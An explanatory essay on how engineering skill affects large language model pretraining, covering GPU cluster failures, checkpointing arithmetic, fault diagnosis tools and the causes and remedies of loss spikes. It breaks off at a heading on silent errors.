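People can draw different conclusions about skill from the history of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By outside estimates, it is a mixture-of-experts model trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 20,000 NVIDIA A100 chips. On one view, a newcomer could not have matched it at once, however much it spent, without a cluster of that size and people who had trained such models on one. Money buys experience slowly because a team has to finish one run, or at least watch it fail, before it can use the lessons in the next. A team that pays for three runs side by side gets three results but cannot use the first to correct the second.

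However, a newcomer in 2023 would have lacked both the cluster and the experience, so its failure to match GPT-4 immediately wouldn't have shown which was scarcer.

In April 2025 Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI, estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. Experience can still be very hard to replace if know-how is scarce only at the frontier. In 2023 a run of GPT-4's size was near the limit of what anyone had attempted. By 2025 OpenAI had trained larger models, and its software and procedures presumably included much of what its engineers had needed to work out earlier.

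Paino's estimate is better evidence about OpenAI than about everyone else. Five to ten people there would start with the company's code, its records of the original run and colleagues who remember it. An outside team of the same size would have none of these. A newcomer may also struggle to hire even five people if only a few hundred in the world have the right experience and most of them work for competitors.

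If know-how is scarce only at the frontier, it affects who leads and by how long, but has little effect on who can eventually train a model of a given quality. An outside company with enough processors and competent engineers should be able to match a frontier model from two years earlier at a moderate extra cost, but should waste much more if it attempts the current scale. If such companies also failed at the older scale, the know-how would not have spread, either because it is hard to learn or because the people who have it keep it secret.

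## Keeping thousands of processors working

Keeping the cluster going is the easiest skill in a large run to measure, because several companies have published how often their runs stopped and how much time they lost. Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that every GPU works on the same step and they all combine their gradients before any of them starts the next one. If one GPU stops responding, the rest stall while waiting for its gradients. The usual communication software can't drop it from the group mid-run, so a person or a program has to stop every process, replace the faulty machine and restart the whole job from the last checkpoint.

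A cluster's failure rate is proportional to its size, as long as the parts fail independently. If each GPU, with its share of the servers, cables and power supplies, halts the run once every m days on average, a cluster of n GPUs halts once every m/n days on average.

### What broke during the training of Llama 3

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times during a 54-day period on 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. They were this frequent because the run used so many parts, even though each was fairly reliable. At this rate, a single GPU would halt the run only once in almost six years.

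*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for a job that Meta runs repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause of unexpected stop | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (computing part) | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
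| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Solid-state disk | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Devices on the server's internal (PCIe) bus | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Other | 68 (16%) | 134 (20%) |

The percentages for Llama 3 are calculated from the counts. Meta's table attributes 30.1% of unexpected stops to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. By these counts, GPUs and their memory caused 64% of the unexpected stops, not the 58.7% Meta states.

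Software handled nearly all of these failures. Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, whereas the OPT-175B team restarted its much smaller job by hand at least 35 times. The Llama 3 job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Each failure also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces this loss, but in a simple system training pauses during each save. Let w be the length of that pause in minutes, T the minutes of training between saves, and M the average number of minutes between failures. Saving then costs a fraction w/T of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys T/2 minutes of work on average. This happens once every M minutes and costs a further T/(2M):

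loss ≈ w/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × w × M)

and a loss of √(2w/M). If a save takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as they did for Llama 3, the best interval is about 19 minutes. The run loses about 10% of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work, before counting the time it takes to restart.

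A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate per GPU would fail every 30 minutes. The best interval between checkpoints would be about 8 minutes, and about 26% of computing time would be lost.

The formula is only rough at this scale because it assumes that failures are rare within any one interval and that nothing breaks during a restart. Here, about a quarter of the intervals would contain a failure. A fuller calculation, in which failures arrive at random and can also interrupt a restart, gives a loss of 24% with instant restarts and 45% with 10-minute restarts.

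The failure rate is uncertain too. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, Llama 3's training run should have failed every half hour, six times as often as it did. The later 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which at eight GPUs per server implies one every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes for that scale. Scaling in proportion works fairly well for estimating failures when a cluster is enlarged with the same kind of parts, but poorly for predicting them in a different cluster.

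The first thing to improve is the pause for saving. By the formula, the loss is proportional to the square root of the pause, so cutting the pause from one minute to one second would reduce the loss from 26% to about 3%. But that leaves the time to restart, which grows with the cluster. At Meta, connecting the GPUs to one another took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Even after much work to speed it up, a full restart at the larger scale took up to 10 minutes. With a 10-minute restart and a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would train for only 44% of the time, not counting repeated work. Faster saving doesn't shorten the restart, so either failures must become rarer or most of the cluster must keep training while a small part restarts.

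### Finding the machine at fault

Not every failure produces an error message that points to a machine. When one GPU hangs, the others wait in the same communication call, and the log stops until a time limit expires, often after 30 or 60 minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,506 hangs over three months, about a tenth of all incidents on the company's training platform. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one of them by hand.

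ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has described two generations of software for this problem. In the first, *MegaScale* (2024), a small program on every server sends regular status reports to a central controller. If the reports or the network traffic stop, the controller pauses the job and has the servers test their own connections. It then blocks the servers that fail and brings in replacements. If the traffic only looks odd, the controller alerts an engineer.

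The second system, ByteRobust, also records what each process is doing at the moment of a hang. Most healthy machines are doing the same thing, so the odd ones stand out. ByteRobust then removes the whole group of machines that the odd ones belong to, before finding out which is broken. In one case it removed six machines and restarted training. Several days of background tests showed that two of the six had defective processors. Removing four good machines for a few days wastes far less computing time than leaving thousands idle during a diagnosis.

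This approach avoids much of the diagnosis that would otherwise require an expert. In one month of large jobs, Wan and colleagues traced the same symptom, an illegal memory access, to user code 41 times and to the infrastructure 21 times. ByteRobust tries simple remedies one at a time. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing a machine that had failed a routine check resolved 33% of failures, retrying the job resolved 23%, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9%. A team can follow this sequence without understanding most of the faults, although somebody had to work out the order and the thresholds.

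Meta's tool finds the server responsible for a hang by reconstructing which GPU is waiting for which and following the chain to its end. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. The test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs, so this is weaker evidence about accuracy at 100,000. The analysis does remain fast at larger scales, taking under 5 seconds even with more than 32,000 GPUs.

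These checks can all miss slow machines because nothing has failed. In a synchronous run, every machine waits for the slowest, and ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines were substantially slower than the rest. Some took about 10% longer to do the same calculations, though a standard test of single GPUs had shown no clear difference. The engineers found them by timing sections of the code on every GPU during real training. Meta's tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time in communication, which is usually the slow one because it starts communicating last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

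ByteDance's runs also slowed down over time. The engineers ruled out the computation and the network, then traced part of the problem to Python's automatic clean-up of unused memory, which interrupted different GPUs at different moments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple remedy. When the company trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it turned off the automatic clean-up and instead ran it on all GPUs together every 50 steps. A new team can copy that in a few lines of code.

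The network time limit that a team forgets to write down also has a real counterpart. ByteDance's network connections would sometimes drop for a few seconds, but the default limit was so short that the job crashed before they recovered. *MegaScale* recommends setting a longer one. But poor connections between network cards, cables and switches caused the drops, and reducing them required quality control on the hardware.

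### Restarting faster, or not stopping at all

After removing a machine, the software needs a replacement. If Meta returned the whole job to its scheduler and requested a fresh set of GPUs, this step alone could take five minutes. Hot spares, machines that are already running and tested, shorten this step considerably. ByteDance estimates from past failures how many machines are likely to fail together, and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for training and gave the other eight less urgent work until the main job needed them.

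Asynchronous saving has greatly reduced the overhead of checkpoints. MegaScale copies the state of each GPU into the server's ordinary memory within seconds, and a background process then writes it to shared storage. When the network is idle, ByteRobust also sends a copy to a second server outside the groups it might remove together, so that evicting a suspect group doesn't destroy both copies. ByteDance could then save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead, which almost eliminates repeated work.

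Elastic training lets the job continue with fewer GPUs. Meta's version divides the GPUs into groups of thousands, called replicas, and uses data parallelism between them. If a GPU fails, only its replica drops out. When the replica is ready to return, it copies the current state from a healthy one while the others train the next step. It then contributes a gradient of zero to that step, so the shared update leaves every replica with the same model.

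Meta tried this once on 98,000 GPUs, in 12 replicas across four buildings. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that it would raise useful time from 44% to 80%. They assume a complete stall of 3 minutes per failure, followed by 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas working:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

(The paper prints 11/18, but the result requires 11/12.) This is a projection from one short test, in which the stall was longer than the projection assumes. The other replicas waited about 3 minutes after the failure and another 100 seconds when the lost replica returned. Two later fixes should cut the total to about 3 minutes, but the team had not yet had the GPUs to check. With the measured delays, the figure would be about 72%.

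Dropping replicas also changes how much data is used at each step, which might harm the model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with models that use 3 billion parameters per token. The loss fluctuated for a while when the researchers removed replicas, but it returned to the level of an undisturbed run, even after they removed three at once for 4,000 steps. Whether this holds for a model a thousand times as large is an open question, and hardly anyone could afford to run the comparison.

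Another method addresses a problem created by newer hardware. To exchange data faster, NVIDIA's recent systems closely connect 72 GPUs in one rack, where earlier ones connected eight. Teams can then use tensor parallelism across, for example, 64 GPUs, but if one fails, the other 63 have to stop too. If 0.1% of GPUs are broken and each is in a different group, about 0.1% × 64 = 6.4% of the cluster is out of use. Simulations in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) give a similar result, with availability falling to 94%. Using Llama 3's failure rate and assuming hardware repairs take three to five days, the paper estimates that such a cluster would be in that condition or worse 81% of the time. A job on 32,000 GPUs would need about 2,500 spares to cover the gap.

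Their method lets a damaged group keep running on its remaining GPUs. If two of 64 fail, the software redistributes the work over the other 62. The group is then slower, so it either takes a smaller share of the data or receives extra electrical power to keep up. In simulation, the first option reduces throughput by about 3%, even with many failures, and the second by less than 1%. The second option requires racks with better power supply and cooling. In a working prototype, the additional data exchange slowed the healthy groups by less than 1%. NVIDIA still calls the method experimental.

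For still larger clusters, *SPARe* (2026) combines checkpoints with duplicated work. This cuts training time by 40–50% on 600,000 GPUs, though again only in simulation.

### How much time production runs lose

| Source | Run | GPUs | Length | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 54 days | over 90% |
| *MegaScale* | ByteDance production run | over 10,000 | several weeks | over 90% |
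| Wan and colleagues | ByteDance production run | 9,600 | three months | up to 97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Repeated Meta job | about 32,000 | – | 95–97% |
| Reflection AI | Beam pretraining | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 77.0% |

The companies don't all measure useful time in the same way. Reflection AI counted 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes as lost time. Excluding those days would raise its figure from 77.0% to about 83%. But goodput also overstates the work done, because it counts the slow period after each restart as fully useful time. On Beam, it typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. Because of these slow periods, the GPUs did about 14% less work per hour of running than at their steady speed. Other companies may have had similar losses that don't appear in their figures.

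Reflection AI's run also gives a rare view of a team improving its goodput partway through. Goodput was 73.2% for roughly the first 80% of the steps. The engineers then stopped the run as planned and installed the fixes they had collected, which adjusted the alert thresholds and checkpoint frequency and improved the detection of faulty hardware. Over the last 3.4 days, goodput was 92.3%. The job did about 26% more useful work per day on the same GPUs, equivalent to adding 1,600 more. The last stretch was short, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

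This is good evidence that skill at running a cluster is worth a lot of money, but weaker evidence that lacking it keeps others from the frontier. Even going from 77% to 97% adds only about 26% to useful compute, which a rich newcomer could buy instead. But companies have more reason to publish good results than bad ones, so some teams probably do much worse than the table suggests. Poor methods would also waste far more compute on 100,000 GPUs, where Meta's older method would have wasted more than half the time.

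### What the software covers and what staff still have to know

Much of this know-how is now in software that anyone can download. The open frameworks already support background saving, and Meta diagnosed hangs in Llama 3's training with PyTorch's Flight Recorder. NVIDIA offers a package of recovery tools, NVRx, which it describes as ready for production. It has also added nonuniform tensor parallelism to the developer version of Megatron Core. There are also several public tools for finding and repairing bad servers, including ones from Meta and NVIDIA. Reflection AI lists these tools but built its own.

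Argonne National Laboratory in the United States is an example of how far a smaller group can get with such tools. Researchers there use TorchTitan to train models of 2 and 20 billion parameters on thousands of Intel GPUs. In *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (2026), Foreman, Nichols and colleagues report that bad servers killed at least five of their jobs in two weeks. They wrote a launcher that requests about 2% more servers than a job needs, reads the log after a crash and replaces the server at fault. Intel's communication library ignored the time limit that should have ended a hung job, so the launcher also restarts any job that has printed nothing for a set time. In May 2026, a run stopped printing after step 37. No message identified the bad server, so the launcher replaced one without knowing whether it was at fault, and training continued.

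Foreman and colleagues expect swapping in spares to work at other sites. They don't expect the same of the settings for exchanging data between GPUs, which need tuning for each combination of hardware and software version. The same is probably true of many thresholds in the larger systems. For example, ByteDance removes a server only after a network fault recurs within five minutes, because some connections recover by themselves. The right threshold depends on how often connections recover in a particular building.

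Some problems that appear only at full scale can be found in advance. Meta built an emulator that runs the training software on ordinary processors and skips the arithmetic. In an emulation of 100,000 GPUs, the replicas took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and later measured the same delay on that cluster. A team without a large cluster can learn part of the work this way, but an emulator can't predict how new chips and cables will break.

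A team depends most on its own staff when its hardware is new. Beam's pretraining ran on NVIDIA's GB300 systems and needed 103 recoveries, compared with about 59 at Llama 3's failure rate per GPU. Several power failures during Reflection AI's training work stopped every machine at once. A bug in NVIDIA's communication library turned network card faults into silent hangs, and the engineers needed a workaround until a new version fixed it. Reflection AI found that how often training was interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its own training software. It kept two engineers on call at all times and tested every repaired server for at least two hours before using it again.

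Experience with one generation of machines only partly carries over to the next. Between Meta's two jobs, faulty GPU processors fell from the most common cause of failure to the fourth most common, partly because engineers had learned to deal with them. Devices on the internal bus, which had caused almost no trouble before, became the second most common cause, in part because of a firmware bug that made disks read-only. Manufacturers eventually fix such bugs for everyone, so later buyers may never encounter them, but the companies that buy new systems first, often those training at the frontier, have to find them during their own runs.

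## Loss spikes and divergence

A run can go wrong even when every machine is working, because the updates can start to make the model worse. The usual sign is a loss spike. Engineers then have to judge whether it matters, since they may repeat work unnecessarily if they intervene too readily, or have to throw away days of training if they wait too long.

### Which jumps in the loss matter

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model, sorts spikes by how long they last. A narrow spike is over in a few steps and does little harm. A wide spike lasts longer and can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. In divergence, the loss rises and doesn't recover unless somebody intervenes.

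The height of a loss spike is a poor guide to whether the loss will fully recover. When Marin, an open research project, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, the loss recovered quickly from many spikes. According to Marin's working notes, the spike that everybody had warned the team about was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss stayed slightly higher afterward.

Software can detect spikes by comparing the loss with its recent values. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, compares the loss with the median over roughly the last 1% of training. The developers let the run continue through a narrow spike but rolled it back after a cluster of wide ones. Most of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training. The developers of GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model from 2022, instead saw spikes become more frequent as training went on, so a team can't assume that spikes will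 become rarer without intervention.

Some jumps in the loss come from the order of the data rather than from instability. Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss shifted and never returned, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. The team's shuffling method had left long stretches of similar documents, so the model was training on different text. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 regular downward spikes in each phase of training. The data software had placed duplicate samples at about the same position in each of 16 files, and the loss dipped whenever the model trained on them again. The developers left the duplicates in because removing them would have been difficult.

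### How a run becomes unstable

One well-understood cause is growth in the attention scores. In an attention layer, the model compares a query vector q for one token with a key vector k for each token it can look back at:

score = q · k / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A token whose score is 10 points higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the attention weight. The scores depend on the product of the query and key parameters, so doubling both quadruples the scores. If the scores keep growing, nearly all the attention weight falls on a single token. Small changes in the scores then hardly affect the output, and the layer gets almost no useful gradient. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman,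 Liu and colleagues (2023) found that every model in their tests with a score above about 10,000 diverged.

The scores at the model's output can drift too. The last layer computes a number y for every token in the vocabulary (a logit), and the probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(yⱼ) over the vocabulary.

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the softmax normalizer Z but none of the probabilities, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop all the logits from drifting up or down together. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this drift in a model of only 2.4 million parameters, whose logits became very negative towards the end of training.

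An update can also be too large for the local curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter x as λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. With learning rate η, one step of plain gradient descent takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is above 2, each step lands on the opposite side of the minimum and further from it. For example, when ηλ is 2.2, x becomes −1.2x. In a real network the curvature varies, and overshooting can carry the parameters into a flatter region where the loss falls again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this in an example with only two parameters, where the loss rises tenfold within two steps and then settles, much like a narrow spike.

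The Adam optimizer complicates this because it uses past gradients to set the step size. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A constant called β₂ sets how much of the second average is kept at each step. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there. If β₂ is 0.999 and the constant for the first average is the usual 0.9, then ten steps later the first average has reached 6.9 but the square root of the second is only 1.4, so the parameter moves 4.9 times as far per step as normal. With β₂ at 0.95, it moves only 1.1 times as far, because the second average adjusts faster.

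Researchers call such a lagging average stale, and Wortsman and colleagues cite several studies in which lowering β₂ eliminated spikes. Increasing the batch size during training can cause the same problem. *COPUS* (2026) reports spikes just after the increase. The learning rate goes up at once, but Adam's average still reflects the old gradients for a few steps.

The 16-bit number format FP16 can't represent values above 65,504. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *GLM-130B* that attention scores in their large trial models exceeded this limit. BF16, another 16-bit format, covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps fewer digits, so between 64 and 128 it can only represent multiples of 0.5. BF16 also took about 15% more memory in their tests and didn't work on some older GPUs, so the team stayed with FP16.

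Data can set off a spike, but usually only when the model is in a vulnerable state. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open model OLMo 2, found that batches where spikes occurred often contained long repeated sequences. It also found that the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling.

Google had reached a similar conclusion with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Its run had about 20 spikes. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200–500 batches of data, and the loss didn't spike again at the same point. When the team trained on the data around the spikes from a different checkpoint, the loss didn't spike either. This is good evidence against the idea that certain documents cause spikes by themselves, though a few are clearly worth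 removing. The Mellum2 developers traced two early spikes to very repetitive sequences, such as one token repeated throughout the context.

### Waiting, rewinding and skipping

When the loss jumps, the team loses nothing by waiting if the spike is brief. Otherwise, it will probably have to repeat every step it trains while it waits.

The usual next move is to rewind, and the hard part is choosing how far. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a newer open model family (like K2-V2, not related to Kimi K2 below), records this in unusual detail. When the loss spiked, a monitor automatically restarted training from a recent checkpoint. In one episode, around step 199,555, the loss jumped from roughly 0.9 to 18, and training restarted from step 199,500. Six of the attempts from there reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Rolling back to step 196,000 meant repeating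 about 3,500 more steps, but the run then got past this point without a spike. As with PaLM, the same stretch of training caused no trouble when the model reached it in a different state.

About a thousand steps later, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and kept spiking near step 200,520. Going back another 500 steps solved the problem. Forty attempts of about 20 steps each come to 800 steps, not counting the restarts, so the deeper rollback would have wasted less compute if done at the outset. The developers left this loop in deliberately, because repeated failure at one step suggests that the checkpoint itself may be bad. Routine recovery was automatic, but an engineer chose how far to go back in these cases. The team made 40 such deeper rollbacks during the run, the longest of 4,217 steps.

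Skipping a few hundred batches discards only a tiny share of the training data. It worked for PaLM, but it doesn't necessarily remove the cause of the spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested it on a model with 162 million parameters by restoring the optimizer to an earlier state and leaving out any batch with an unusually high loss, but more spikes followed. Results from a model that small are weak evidence about a frontier run, although the developers of DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, also found that rollbacks helped only for a while.

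To avoid losing data, the Ling developers cancelled the update that caused a spike and mixed its data back into later batches at random. The OLMo 2 developers removed any document in which a phrase of up to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more. They also excluded such sequences from the loss if any got through to training. This made spikes in the gradient rarer but didn't eliminate them.

Lowering the learning rate, as the OPT-175B team did, makes overshooting less likely. But it also slows learning, and nobody can easily tell how much better the model would have been at the old rate.

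### Repairs at GLM-130B and Marin

If spikes keep returning, a team may have to change the training method or the model itself. Zeng and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI, needed months to make GLM-130B stable and had more than 30 failed trials at the 100-billion-parameter scale. They had access to their 768 GPUs for only 60 days, so a failure during the main run would have used up scarce training time.

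They noticed that a sudden rise in the size of the gradient usually came a few steps before a collapse. The source was often the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Early in training, its gradients could be orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. The team's remedy fits in one line:

embedding = α × embedding + (1 − α) × frozen copy of embedding

The two terms add up to the original embedding, so the model's predictions don't change. But gradients flow only through the first term, so with α at 0.1 the embedding layer receives a tenth of its normal gradient. In tests this removed most of the spikes. The final run still diverged three times late in training, and each time the team recovered it by shrinking the gradient further. The developers of BLOOM, another large open model of 2022, normalised the embeddings instead, which Zeng and colleagues rejected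 because it made the model worse.

Marin's case is more instructive about skill, because the eventual fix was already well known. The team had trained an 8-billion-parameter model without trouble, and trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had also gone smoothly. So it left out QK-Norm, a common safeguard that keeps attention scores from growing. When the 32-billion-parameter run began to spike, the team asked for advice in public. Some people said the run was doomed, while others said the spikes looked acceptable.

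The engineers first tried to limit the damage. At about step 56,400 they lowered the maximum size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2. They had noticed that an unusually large update came before every loss spike, so at about step 72,200 they began to shrink any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. Then they added a rule to skip outliers altogether. They also accidentally switched off the limit on updates for several thousand steps. The measures softened the spikes but didn't stop them, and around step 80,000 the loss failed to return to its old level.

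Next they reconstructed the optimizer's state from an earlier good checkpoint, which kept the run steady for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. They also switched to Muon, a newer optimizer, which looked promising until the loss began to climb. Finally they added QK-Norm, kept the existing weights and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps.

Adding QK-Norm partway through training eliminated Marin's loss spikes, though it made the loss worse at first. The loss caught up after 6.5 billion tokens according to Marin's working notes, or about 10 billion according to its later retrospective. At Marin's batch size, that is only 200 to 300 steps. Starting again with QK-Norm would have discarded 2.7 trillion tokens of training, or 42% of the 6.4 trillion in the finished model.

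Changing the architecture therefore took surprisingly few resources, fewer than the earlier attempts and the time people spent on them. A team with more experience might have added QK-Norm at the start. But the Marin engineers had also been misled by their experience, since several models had trained well without it. They point out that Meta trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better settings might have been enough.

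### Preventing instability

QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size before the model multiplies them, so larger weights alone no longer produce larger scores. Wortsman and colleagues used it to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3, far above the usual range. Raschka, in *QK-Norm*, lists OLMo 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 among the models that include it. The OLMo 2 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of QK-Norm because, as Raschka points out, the developers also moved other normalisation steps. Marin's switch is better evidence, since the team changed little else.

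For drifting output logits, the standard remedy is the z-loss, which the PaLM team introduced. It adds a small penalty to the ordinary loss:

z-loss = 10⁻⁴ × (log Z)²

The penalty is zero when Z is 1, so minimizing it helps keep the logits from drifting. Marin included it throughout the last phase of the 32-billion-parameter run because its 8-billion-parameter model had become unstable at the same phase, even at a low learning rate. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, also prevented the drift in the larger models that Wortsman and colleagues tested.

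Their main contribution was to show that researchers can reproduce both problems without a large cluster. Small models become unstable in the same way if the learning rate is high enough, and the same remedies work. Without QK-Norm, the learning rate at which a model diverges falls as the model grows, so a rate that is safe for a small model can make a large one diverge.

They also predicted a failure. They measured the largest attention score in a series of models, fitted a curve and extrapolated it to 4.8 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.01 and without QK-Norm, the predicted score exceeded 10,000, the level above which earlier models had diverged. They then trained the larger model, and it diverged.

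The same approach revealed a problem that hadn't yet caused a visible failure. Adam adds a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. As models grew, their gradients shrank to about the size of this constant, which made the updates too small. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

With this procedure, a team with modest hardware can predict some of the problems an expert would foresee, but only those it knows how to measure. The experiments dealt mainly with slow divergence rather than sudden spikes, and a 4.8-billion-parameter model is hundreds of times smaller than the largest recent ones.

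### Kimi K2 and a limit on attention scores

The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced a version of the attention problem that QK-Norm couldn't solve. It trained its trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, with Muon. Models learn more from each token with Muon than with Adam, but attention scores also grew faster in Moonshot's experiments, passing 1,000 in a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model. QK-Norm needs the full keys, but Kimi K2 stores them in compressed form to save memory and never fully reconstructs them when people use the model.

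*Kimi K2* (2025) describes the result, QK-Clip. After each update, the software checks the largest score that each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) has just produced. If the score S exceeds a limit τ, the software calculates

γ = τ / S

and multiplies both the query and key weights of that head by √γ. Suppose the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400. Then γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so both sets of weights are halved. On the same input, the head's largest score would now be 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100. Heads below the limit keep their weights.

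This rule applies to a standard attention head. In Kimi K2, part of each score depends on the position of the tokens, and all heads share the key for that part. Changing the shared key would disturb heads that were working normally, so the software leaves it unchanged and multiplies the head's own positional query weights by the full 0.25. Both parts of the score still shrink to a quarter.

During Kimi K2's training, the largest scores quickly rose to the limit of 100, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of the steps, though the limit stayed the same. Moonshot reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. Its published loss curve, which is unsmoothed, shows no spikes but omits the very beginning of training. The result is impressive for a trillion-parameter model, but it comes from one run, and Moonshot didn't train a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip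 for comparison. In *Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival technique, a small model trained at a very high learning rate diverged with Moonshot's version of Muon as well as with plain Muon.

### Old remedies and new instabilities

Teams now have something close to a standard recipe for handling the older causes. A team can copy QK-Norm, the z-loss and automatic rollback, and set β₂ to 0.95, as both the GLM-130B and DeepSeek-V4 developers did. Meta had few spikes when it trained Llama 3 405B and never had to intervene because of divergence.

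Newer designs have gone beyond this recipe. DeepSeek trained the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion parameters active per token, which comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule. This is just over a quarter of the compute for Llama 3 405B, yet *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports notable instability, so the amount of compute can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3 was a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, and Meta trained it with a version of Adam, while DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture of experts trained mostly with Muon.

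DeepSeek's engineers found that the spikes always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make those values more extreme. They therefore had the software choose the experts for each token with parameters from some steps earlier, while the main network uses its current parameters. This adds about 20% to the training time while it is on. The software turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback, then returns to normal training, so the total added time is negligible. The engineers also capped certain values inside the experts at 10. Both measures worked, but DeepSeek acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand why.

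Trinity Large also had trouble with its router, but the suspected cause was the rule for balancing the experts, and switching to a different rule fixed it. An engineer who had solved one of these problems would have known to check the router in the other model, which might have saved time, but couldn't have reused the same fix.

Foreman and colleagues at Argonne compared five optimizers on a 2-billion-parameter model with very large batches. Only SophiaG, which estimates the curvature of the loss, remained stable with a low loss. At 80 billion parameters, however, both SophiaG and Muon diverged. With Muon, numbers overflowed in BF16 during the repeated matrix multiplications used to compute an update. As of June 2026, the group didn't know whether the algorithms or the number format caused the divergence. DeepSeek runs the same kind of calculation in BF16 on a much larger model and finds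 it stable, so the format alone is unlikely to be the cause.

The remedies spread much more easily than the ability to find them. QK-Clip takes a few lines of code, and a team can cap a value at 10 without knowing why it helps. A newcomer that copies a proven design therefore needs little diagnostic skill, at least for this part of the work, but one that tries a new design needs people who can trace a spike to a particular component while an expensive cluster sits idle. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the Trinity developers all did this, which suggests that the skill isn't confined to one or two companies. However, all three had models that came out well enough to publish, so teams that lacked the skill may be missing from the evidence.

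## Errors that degrade a run without stopping it

A silent error makes the model worse without causing a crash or a loss spike that would alert engineers. The network usually keeps learning, so the loss still falls. To notice the error, someone would have to know how low the loss should be, and for a model that nobody has trained before, the best available estimate is an extrapolation from smaller models.

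Even a small increase in the final loss can cancel the benefit of a lot of compute. If the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. A fault that raises the final loss by 1%, say from 2.00 to 2.02, then cancels the benefit of about 22% more compute, since 1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22. Few people would spot a gap of that size on a loss curve, particularly without a correct curve to compare it with.

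### A random seed in SmolLM3

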